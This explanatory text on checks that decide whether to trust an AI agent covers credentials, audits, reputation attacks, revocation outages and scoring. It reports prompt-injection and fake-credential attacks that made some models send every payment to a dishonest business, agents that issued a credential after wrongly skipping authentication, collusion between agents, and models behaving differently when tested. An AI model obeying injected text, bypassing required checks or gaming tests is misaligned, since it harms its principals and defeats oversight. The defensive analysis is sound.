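An issuer can acquire a record more cheaply with fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real interaction, such as a payment. This rule would have discarded at least 98.7% of the existing feedback on every chain. It also excludes honest people who used a free service or paid in some other way.

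*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can fake payments by paying itself from its own accounts, losing only the transaction fee. The paper puts that fee at $0.017 on average. To counter such payments, it proposes counting only connections that pass through a provider the client already pays.

Suppose the company has paid the security laboratory $4,000. Another client has paid the same laboratory $3,000 and the Nagoya laboratory $5,000. This client connects the company to Nagoya, but the connection counts for only $3,000, the smallest of the three payments. To forge the same connection, Nagoya would have to pay the security laboratory $3,000 through a fake client. Payments among Nagoya's own accounts can't raise the figure.

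Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's score under this method can't exceed the amount it has paid to providers it doesn't control. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the client already uses, and that no honest customers have paid the attacker. They tested this and other methods on records from x402, a payment system for agents, by checking how often the provider each method ranked first was the one a buyer chose next.

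| Method of ranking providers | Next choice ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's best method predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Counting all customers looks safest in the third column only because the leading provider had so many. An attacker who only wants a place in the top 25 needs $310.

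These costs are still small for an attacker with one valuable target. Taking first place with the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. That would not deter a bad agent that could gain $2 million from one contract. The attacker also receives a real service for its money, so its net cost may be lower.

Anduin can't help a client that hasn't yet paid anyone, and it can't rate a provider until someone connected to the client has used that provider. Repeat business also shows only that customers were willing to pay, and they may have chosen an auditor because it is lenient.

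### Limiting the damage

A client can accept that some fake reputations will succeed and limit how much money depends on them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system for agents designed around this idea. Participants extend credit lines to others they trust, beginning with a few chosen roots. The system approves a payment only if the credit lines between payer and payee can carry the full amount, and it reserves that credit until the buyer gives a verdict. If the verdict is good, the system releases the credit and adds a direct line between payer and payee, but if it is bad, the system destroys the reserved credit.

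If honest participants have extended two credit lines of $10 each to a group of fake agents, the group can put at most $20 of the participants' money at risk at once. Creating more fakes or inflating the credit between them doesn't change this. When Zhang and colleagues added as many as 10,000 fake identities in a test, the exposure stayed at its limit. The exposure grew 10,000-fold under two simpler policies, one that counted positive ratings and one that totalled the value of past dealings.

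This protection also blocks many honest payments. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments were larger than the credit lines could carry by any route. Denser artificial networks did much better. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, a substantial addition to a purchase worth a few cents. A new provider can buy initial credit by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to that credit. The fee stops attackers from getting credit for free, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

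The limit applies to money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses. If a buyer doesn't notice a failure before the deadline, the system releases the credit and the same provider can cheat again. Buyers may take months to notice a leaked contract, so this weakness is serious for claims about confidentiality.

The company can apply the same principle to issuers without a blockchain. It could cap the total value of contracts that depend on Nagoya's credentials at $100,000. Fake ratings or endorsements would then not raise the amount at risk. To avoid repeated losses, the company should count each contract towards the cap until a leak would probably have surfaced, not just until the translation is finished. However, if Nagoya is honest, the cap will give it less work than it deserves.

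### Betrayal after good conduct

An issuer may behave well for years and then sell one false verdict for a large sum. Gatta and colleagues use a model to explain why a good record can encourage this. A better and longer record attracts more business, which makes the record more valuable to keep but also gives its holder more to steal.

Let *v* be the value of the work that an agent handles in a month, *f* its fee as a share of *v*, *θ* the share it could steal, and *R* the cost of starting again. A stake is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Let *s* be the stake as a share of *v*, and *a* the monthly cost of tying up each dollar of it. Ignoring the cost of doing the work well, cheating brings in more than honesty in the current month if

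(*θ* − *f* − *s* · (1 − *a*)) · *v* > *R*.

If an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles each month, could steal 60% of that money, and has no stake to lose, and starting again costs $5,000, then cheating is profitable only once it handles more than about $9,100 a month. A dishonest agent might therefore work faithfully on small jobs and steal $60,000 when its monthly volume reaches $100,000. An auditor can cheat in a similar way by taking bribes, and bad providers will pay more for a pass from an auditor that many clients trust.

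At that volume, a stake of about $50,500 would remove the immediate gain from cheating. If tying up money costs 1% a month, the stake costs the agent $505 a month, a tenth of its fee income. An agent with valuable future business would need a smaller stake, because it would also lose that business by cheating. Gatta and colleagues warn that stakes make honest work more expensive, and small auditors may be unable to raise the money.

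Somebody also has to establish that the agent cheated. A contributor to the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* argues that a stake without a way to verify work and settle disputes gives too little security for most uses. When an auditor gives a false verdict, it is hard to tell a bribe from an honest mistake. Taking the stake for every false verdict would punish auditors that examine difficult agents, but requiring proof of a bribe would let most offenders keep their money. The stake must also stay locked long enough for false verdicts to be discovered.

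A long good record can hide a later betrayal. Suppose an auditor has caught 300 bad agents without a miss and then misses five in a row. The Beta estimate of its miss rate rises only from 0.3% to 2%, although something has clearly gone wrong. The company should also look at the latest cases separately, or give older cases less weight.

Giving older cases less weight also limits how much evidence an auditor can build up. If an auditor has one known case a month and each case loses 5% of its weight every month, the total weight never exceeds 20 cases, so even a perfect auditor could never show a miss rate below about 14%. The company can avoid this by keeping the full record and treating two misses in the last ten cases as a reason to investigate.

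### Whose score it is

Raskar and colleagues describe reputation scores as embedded in the record that an agent presents, which leaves open who signs them. If the agent's provider or the auditor signs the score, that is self-certification again. If a rating service signs it, that service is another issuer, and the client needs a reason to trust it before using the score.

The agent also decides which scores to carry, so a provider could collect scores from five services and include only the highest, much as it could hide failed audits. A client also can't tell from a single number such as 87 whether it is based on five cases or 500, so Gatta and colleagues treat the score and the depth of the record behind it as separate quantities.

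Scores in one market don't reliably predict scores in another either. Xiong and colleagues compared the ratings of agents registered on more than one chain and found no significant correlation across chains.

No single score could suit every client. EigenTrust's scores depend on whom the client trusts at the start, and Anduin's depend on whom the client has paid. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is a public history, from trust, which depends on a threshold that each client sets privately for the task. A client may therefore trust an auditor for hotel reviews but not for confidential contracts.

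The ERC-8004 standard stores feedback and, according to Ethereum, leaves the scoring to specialised services. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw mean on Base and calculates its own score from 0 to 100. Such a service can save a client work, but a client that relies on it also accepts its choice of reviewers and weights.

The purchasing agent's company should calculate its own scores from cases it can check. In the planted-fault test, the security laboratory missed 12 of 100 faults and the test team missed 15. The Beta estimates of their miss rates are 12.7% and 15.7%, and the laboratory's true rate probably lies between 7% and 20%. Both estimates are higher than the 10% the company had assumed for its auditors, and it can now use them to work out how much to rely on each.

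A company with few cases can exchange them with other clients, perhaps through the translation council. Members should share individual cases, each with the agent's version, the claim, the verdict, the date and what later proved true. Each member can then leave out cases it doubts, count accuracy and confidentiality separately, and add a new case without asking anyone to recalculate a score.

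## Combining the checks into one decision

The purchasing agent's company now has a whitelist, a rule on how many audits must agree, and its own estimate of each auditor's miss rate. When an agent asks for work, software has to turn all of this into one decision. A sensible order is:

1. Check the signature against the key in the whitelist. Until this passes, anyone could have written the credential, including the address it gives for its revocation list.
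2. Check the dates and the revocation list. If the issuer has withdrawn the credential, nothing else in it matters.
3. Check that one whitelist entry covers the issuer, the claim and the agent.
4. Compare the version that the auditors tested with the version now running. An audit of another version can't count in step 5.
5. Count the independent audits that remain.
6. Look up the record of each auditor that counted.
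7. Set the agent's permissions according to the damage it could do and the strength of the evidence.

This order mostly saves work. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs no network, whereas a person may need an afternoon to find out whether two auditors share an owner. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may delegate to one another, also stops at the first failed check and treats the order as a matter of convenience, not security. A precise reason for refusal still helps. If the reason is "no whitelist entry for confidentiality", the Osaka firm knows to find another auditor, and if it is "revoked", the firm knows to call the issuer.

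The order of the checks can matter when there are delays between them. If the purchasing agent checks for revocation on Monday and somebody finishes reviewing the audits on Thursday, the revocation result is three days old. The client should repeat steps 2 and 4 just before it hands over any work.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives a shorter procedure with four phases. The client first checks the signatures from the agent's certificate up to a root it trusts, and checks that no link grants more than the one above it. It then hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. In the third phase it compares the agent's trust tier with the tier of the resource, and in the fourth it checks for revocation. The result is DENY if any check fails and ALLOW otherwise. Verification takes about 97 microseconds.

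Zhou's procedure covers steps 1 to 4 and part of step 7, although the printed version has no separate step for the certificate's start and end dates. It doesn't count audits or use reputation, so it would admit an untested agent if a trusted organisation vouched for it. Its tool check is useful because it runs on every request. If an agent certified only to write code gains a web browser, the hash changes and the agent loses access. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so a provider could rewrite the code without changing the hash.

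### Three outcomes for every check

If software can only return ALLOW or DENY, it has to choose one even when a check gives no answer. In *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a third result, "indeterminate". Their document is a draft by Huawei engineers for an IETF working group, not an adopted standard. In their model, each result also records who produced it, when, and how long it stays fresh. After that time, a "valid" result becomes indeterminate.

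All of the company's first six checks can end this way.

| Check | Invalid | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It doesn't match the text | The client can't obtain the key |
| Expiry and revocation | The issuer has revoked the credential | The server doesn't answer |
| Issuer scope | The whitelist excludes the claim | The credential names no claim type |
| Running version | The hashes differ | The provider supplies no hash |
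| Independent audits | An auditor found a leak | Only one of two reports has arrived |
| Auditor's record | Its miss rate is above the limit | It has too few known cases |

Treating an indeterminate result as valid lets an attacker get in by withholding information, but if the client treats it as invalid, an honest agent loses work because someone else's server is broken. Invalid and indeterminate results also call for different responses, since a client should refuse an agent with a proven leak but can ask for a missing report.

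Jiang and colleagues let the client choose among five decisions: allow, allow with constraints, ask for more credentials, hold for review, and deny. They impose two rules on any policy. An indeterminate result never counts as valid, and the default decision for a high-risk request with any indeterminate result cannot be "allow". The second rule is weak because the client decides which requests are high-risk and may override the default. The client also lists the credentials it expects, so that a missing one produces an indeterminate result instead of going unnoticed.

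The idea has a precedent in electronic signatures. According to *Signature validation*, documentation for the signature-checking program DSS, validation under the standard ETSI EN 319 102-1 returns "indeterminate" when there is too little information to judge a signature. A 2025 European Union regulation lists that standard among its references for qualified validation services.

Zhou also uses a third result, but only in a separate test that reruns an agent's model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If the agent does not commit to reproducible output, the test returns "inconclusive" and the agent drops one trust tier. This is a good use of the third result because the agent can still work while the client takes less risk.

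Programs should pass the outcome to each other as a separate data field, so that it isn't lost in a summary. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that many language models approve risky actions far more often when a summary drops the word "unverified".

### When the revocation server doesn't answer

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to send a contract to the Osaka agent at 10:20, and the server holding the laboratory's revocation list is unreachable. The client's last copy of the list dates from 9:00 and shows that the credential had not been revoked. The client can refuse, proceed without checking for revocation, or rely on the copy.

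Refusing lowers availability. It also lets outsiders stop the company's work, since anyone who can flood the server with traffic can halt every job that depends on it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US standards agency on checking every request wherever it comes from, warns of similar attacks on the systems that make access decisions. It suggests running copies of those systems in several places, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

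Proceeding is less safe than waiting. Let *D* be the cost of waiting and *L* the loss if the issuer has revoked the credential and the agent misuses the contract. Proceeding makes sense only if the chance of revocation is below *D*/*L*. If waiting costs $200 and misuse would cost $2 million, that limit is 1 in 10,000.

If the outage is accidental, the risk is well within the limit. If issuers revoke 2% of credentials a year, the chance that the laboratory revoked this one in the 80 minutes since 9:00 is about 1 in 330,000. But a thief with a revoked credential has a strong reason to cause an outage. If even one such outage in 1,000 is caused by a thief who is now asking for the contract, the risk is ten times the limit. Revocation therefore doesn't protect a client that always proceeds during an outage from a thief who can block a server.

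A client that relies on the copy may miss recent revocations. With a one-hour limit on its age, the 9:00 copy expired at 10:00, so the result at 10:20 is indeterminate. With a 24-hour limit, the client could work without the server for most of a day, but it would accept a credential revoked at 9:01 until 9:00 the next morning. If the purchasing agent sends out ten contracts a day, a thief using that credential could receive up to ten of them.

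*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for passing permissions from agent to agent, is one of the stricter designs. The client checks revocation at every link in the chain and never reuses an earlier "valid" result. This prevents stale answers but makes outages more likely to stop work. If a chain depends on four servers that fail independently and are each up 99% of the time, all four are up only about 96% of the time.

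With the five-minute credentials that Raskar and colleagues propose, a client hardly needs a revocation list, but a six-minute outage at the issuer leaves every agent without a valid credential. Having several sources for the list helps more than shortening the credentials' lifetime. Because the issuer signs the list, an agent or an unrelated server can deliver a recent copy, and the client can check its signature and age.

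The purchasing agent could accept a copy up to 24 hours old for hotel reviews and up to five minutes old for contracts and payments. If the copy is too old, the purchasing agent should hold the job and try again, because a server's failure to answer is not evidence against the agent being checked.

### Strict rules or a score

NIST distinguishes two ways of combining evidence. A criteria-based rule grants access only if every condition holds. With a score-based rule, the client adds up weighted values and compares the total with a threshold. If the total falls short, the client can refuse access or grant reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

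Under a strict rule, which requires an agent to pass every check, the client turns away more good agents as it adds checks. If each of six checks wrongly stops 2% of good agents, independently of the others, the client loses about 11% of them. NIST expects wrongful refusals when an organisation first introduces such rules, followed by a period of tuning.

With a score, an agent can pass despite one weak result, but a high reputation can also make up for a missing audit. Suppose the company gives 20 points for a matching version, 20 for each of up to two audits, and up to 40 for the auditors' average rating, and requires 70 to pass. The Osaka agent has two audits by auditors who average 80 out of 100, so it scores 20 + 40 + 32 = 92. An agent with only the laboratory's audit scores 20 + 20 + 32 = 72 and also passes. A dishonest provider that invents two auditors and buys them ratings of 99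 scores higher than both, at nearly 100.

The weights cause this problem. An item should add to the score only if good agents are more likely to have it than bad ones. A rating that costs a few cents on an open registry doesn't meet this condition. A failed signature check should carry so much negative weight that no other item could offset it, which makes the check a strict rule again.

The company can combine the two approaches by using strict rules to decide whether to admit an agent and a score to decide how much to trust it with. A good record can then earn an admitted agent more work, but can't replace an audit that the job requires.

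### One policy, three agents

Suppose the company's policy has two levels. All work requires a valid signature, a matching whitelist entry and a matching version. Low-stakes work also requires one audit and a revocation list no more than 24 hours old. High-stakes work requires two independent audits and a list no more than five minutes old. An audit counts only if the company estimates the auditor's miss rate to be below 20%. The laboratory (12.7%) and the test team (15.7%) both qualify.

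Three agents apply while the revocation server is down and the company's copy of the revocation list is three hours old. The first translates hotel reviews, and the second pays suppliers' invoices. The third comes from an unknown provider, has a single thorough audit by the laboratory, and asks for access to confidential contracts.

| Check | Review translator | Payment agent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
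| Signature, issuer and version | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Revocation | Valid | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Independent audits | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditors' records | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Decision | Allow, for public text only | Hold until the server answers | Ask for a second audit, offer hotel reviews meanwhile |

The three-hour-old copy is recent enough for hotel reviews but too old for payments. The newcomer can do some work but gets no confidential contracts. Under the score described above, its 72 points would have qualified it for those contracts immediately, while a rule requiring two audits for all work would have excluded it entirely.

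When the server is back, the company still has to decide how much money the payment agent may control at once. It can divide the average loss it will tolerate by the chance that an agent is bad despite having passed. Suppose one payment agent in ten is bad and would steal everything it controls, the company tolerates an average loss of $100 per agent, and each auditor fails 5% of good agents. Suppose also that a planted-fault test for payments gave the same results as the one for leaks, in which the laboratory and the test team both missed 7 of the 100 faults.

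Without any audit, the chance that the agent is bad is 10% and the cap is $1,000. If the agent passes the laboratory's audit, the chance falls to about 1.5% and the cap rises to $6,800. Passing the test team's audit as well lowers the chance to just under 1% and raises the cap to about $10,500. The second audit adds so little because the two auditors tend to miss the same faults. If their misses were unrelated, passing both audits would raise the cap to about $41,000.

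### The cheapest way in

An attacker will look for the check that is cheapest to defeat. The table assumes that an audit costs $1,000 and that the auditors miss faults at the rates found in the company's test (12% for the laboratory and 7% for both together).

| Design | Cheapest route for a bad agent | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check alone | Sign its own claims | Nothing |
| Score that accepts any auditor | Invent two auditors and buy ratings | A few cents |
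| Score that accepts only listed auditors | Get past the laboratory | $8,300 |
| Two listed auditors, version checked | Get past both | $16,000 |
| Two listed auditors, version not checked | Pass honestly, then change the agent | $2,000 |

The $16,000 estimate is for an attacker who keeps submitting new faulty agents under new names and pays for the second audit only when an agent passes the first. The attacker would need about 14 attempts, at an average of $1,120 each. Letting a good rating replace the second audit roughly halves the attacker's cost.

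The version check is worth more to the company than the second audit, but it is easy to cheat. In the system Nguyen and Husain describe, the machine that hosts the calling agent reports which model, tools and system prompt are running. They acknowledge that a compromised host could send a false report. A dishonest provider controls its own host, so it may still be able to gain entry for about $2,000. Hardware that signs its own measurements would raise that cost, and so would tests from ordinary customer accounts.

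An attack that costs $16,000 loses money against a single client with a $10,500 cap. But the same two audits may satisfy ten clients with similar policies, and the attacker could then gain up to $105,000. A client that considers only its own contracts when setting its cap will set it too high.

### Who runs the checks

The purchasing agent runs on a language model, so the company could describe the policy to it in a prompt. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025). They gave each agent credentials from an issuer and a decentralized identifier, which is a name tied to a key that the agent controls. Separate tools did the cryptography, but the agents' language models decided which step came next and passed the credentials between the tools and the other agent.

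The agents worked in two groups, built with different software. Within each group, two agents had to authenticate each other and one then had to issue the other a credential. In a third test, agents from different groups had to authenticate each other. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran the first two tests 100 times with each of several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the third test 10 times with each.

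GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded in one group and in the test between groups, but it often failed in the other group, although the instructions were largely the same. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others waited indefinitely after a successful authentication. In several cases the model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing along a credential, so the signature no longer matched. Cryptography and key lookup took less than 1% of the total time, and the models took nearly all the rest.

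Most of these failures only stopped the process, which is inconvenient but safe. In one run, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that checking one side was enough. They then issued the credential, against their instructions. This happened only once in several hundred runs, but no attacker was trying to cause it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on their implementation and don't prove that the approach is unworkable, but they still plan to move credential handling into ordinary code.

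Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested what happens when businesses try to mislead the model. In a simulated market, customers' agents chose among restaurants or building contractors. A dishonest business could add one of five kinds of manipulation to its description, and an honest description served as a control. One kind was fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing, a James Beard nomination and an A+ health rating. The others were invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model.

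The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business and averaged the count over five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the business less than one payment, although Gemini gave it 1.6 after the stronger injection in the restaurant market. Fake credentials and invented reviews increased payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Prompt injection often made those two models and GPT-4o send every payment to the dishonest business.

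The fake credentials were plain text, so the models had no signature to check and could only judge whether a claim sounded plausible. Code that reads only signed credentials would have ignored them all. Models in the same market also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so an agent could beat better-audited rivals just by replying faster. The purchasing agent's software should therefore run its checks before any offer reaches the model.

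These models date from 2025, and newer ones resist simple forgeries better. In *SudoBench* (2026), ten models followed a false statement of identity or permission in 25 of 300 runs, and six of the ten never did. Names can also mislead, and *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) treats the identity an agent displays as untrusted input.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions and that ordinary code outside the model should make the final decision. Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure (November 2026) measures the benefit. Its roughly 350 lines of Python check a request when it arrives, just before the agent's model runs, and at each database read or write. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on five models, with 75 planned trials of each attack.

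| | No checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks stopped | 43% | 84% |
| Swapped model stopped | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt stopped | 27% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction stopped | 15% | 75% |
| Prompt injection stopped | 51% | 52% |
| Collusion between agents stopped | 31% | 32% |
| Normal tasks completed | 91% | 92% |

The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. Without them, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Where a check fully covered an attack, the outcome was the same regardless of the model or the wording.

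The 84% depends on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, and they designed the system to stop many of them, so it doesn't measure the chance that a client is safe. Some of the figures behind it come from reasoning about how the checks work, not from trials. Code fails wherever its rules don't match what happens. For example, the rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number, which some models left out. Rules can't stop collusion between authorised agents if it looks the same as legitimate teamwork, so the system only flags it for review.

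A language model is still useful for reading an audit report written in ordinary prose. It can extract the claim, the version and the number of failures, and the code can then apply the policy. A misleading report might cause the model to report a pass incorrectly, so the model's output should be able to make the decision stricter but never more lenient. The client holds the job if the model marks a report as covering the wrong claim, but a person has to confirm an unclear report that the model rates as good enough.

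Moving the policy into code also makes whoever can edit that code a target. NIST advises logging and auditing every configuration change. So no employee at the company should be able to add an issuer or raise a cap alone.

### What an acceptance policy cannot catch

An agent can pass every check honestly and still fail on a job unlike any in its audits. Neither auditor tested the Osaka agent on a document as long as 900 pages, so it might keep ordinary contracts confidential but leak a 900-page one that it has to split into parts. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently, so good audit results may not carry over to real work.

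More testing narrows this gap slowly. Zhou uses the same kind of upper bound as for an auditor with no known misses. If a client reruns an agent's declared model on 200 random inputs and the outputs match every time, it can be 99% confident that they would differ on at most 2.3% of similar inputs. That could still be up to 230 documents out of 10,000. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs unlike those in the test, and an agent that runs exactly the declared model has all of that model's faults.

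Permissions can limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. Tomašev and colleagues suggest considering how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily someone can check the result. A failure by the payment agent would be serious and hard to undo, so the company could let it prepare payments but not send them. Separate code would compare each payment with an invoice, allow only known suppliers, and wait an hour before releasing the money. The review translator needs no such precautions, because the company can correct a badly translated review later.

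Repeated checks limit how long a problem lasts. Under the design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an agent gets a short-lived access token only after verification, and loses its credential if a later check of its setup fails. Suppose the payment agent sends 20 payments of $500 each per hour, and somebody tampers with it just after a check. If its token lasts 15 minutes, it can misdirect about $2,500 before the next check. If the token lasts a day and the company keeps refilling the account, the loss could reach $240,000.

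Repeating the credential checks helps only if something in the credentials or the version has changed. An agent that was bad from the start will keep passing, so the company also has to watch what it does. NIST gives the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The company could likewise flag an agent that requests far more documents than its jobs require.

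Monitoring the agent works better for protecting payments than confidential information, because a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but the company can't take back a contract once a competitor has read it. For confidential work, the company should therefore limit what the agent receives, for example by replacing names and prices with placeholders and sending one contract at a time.
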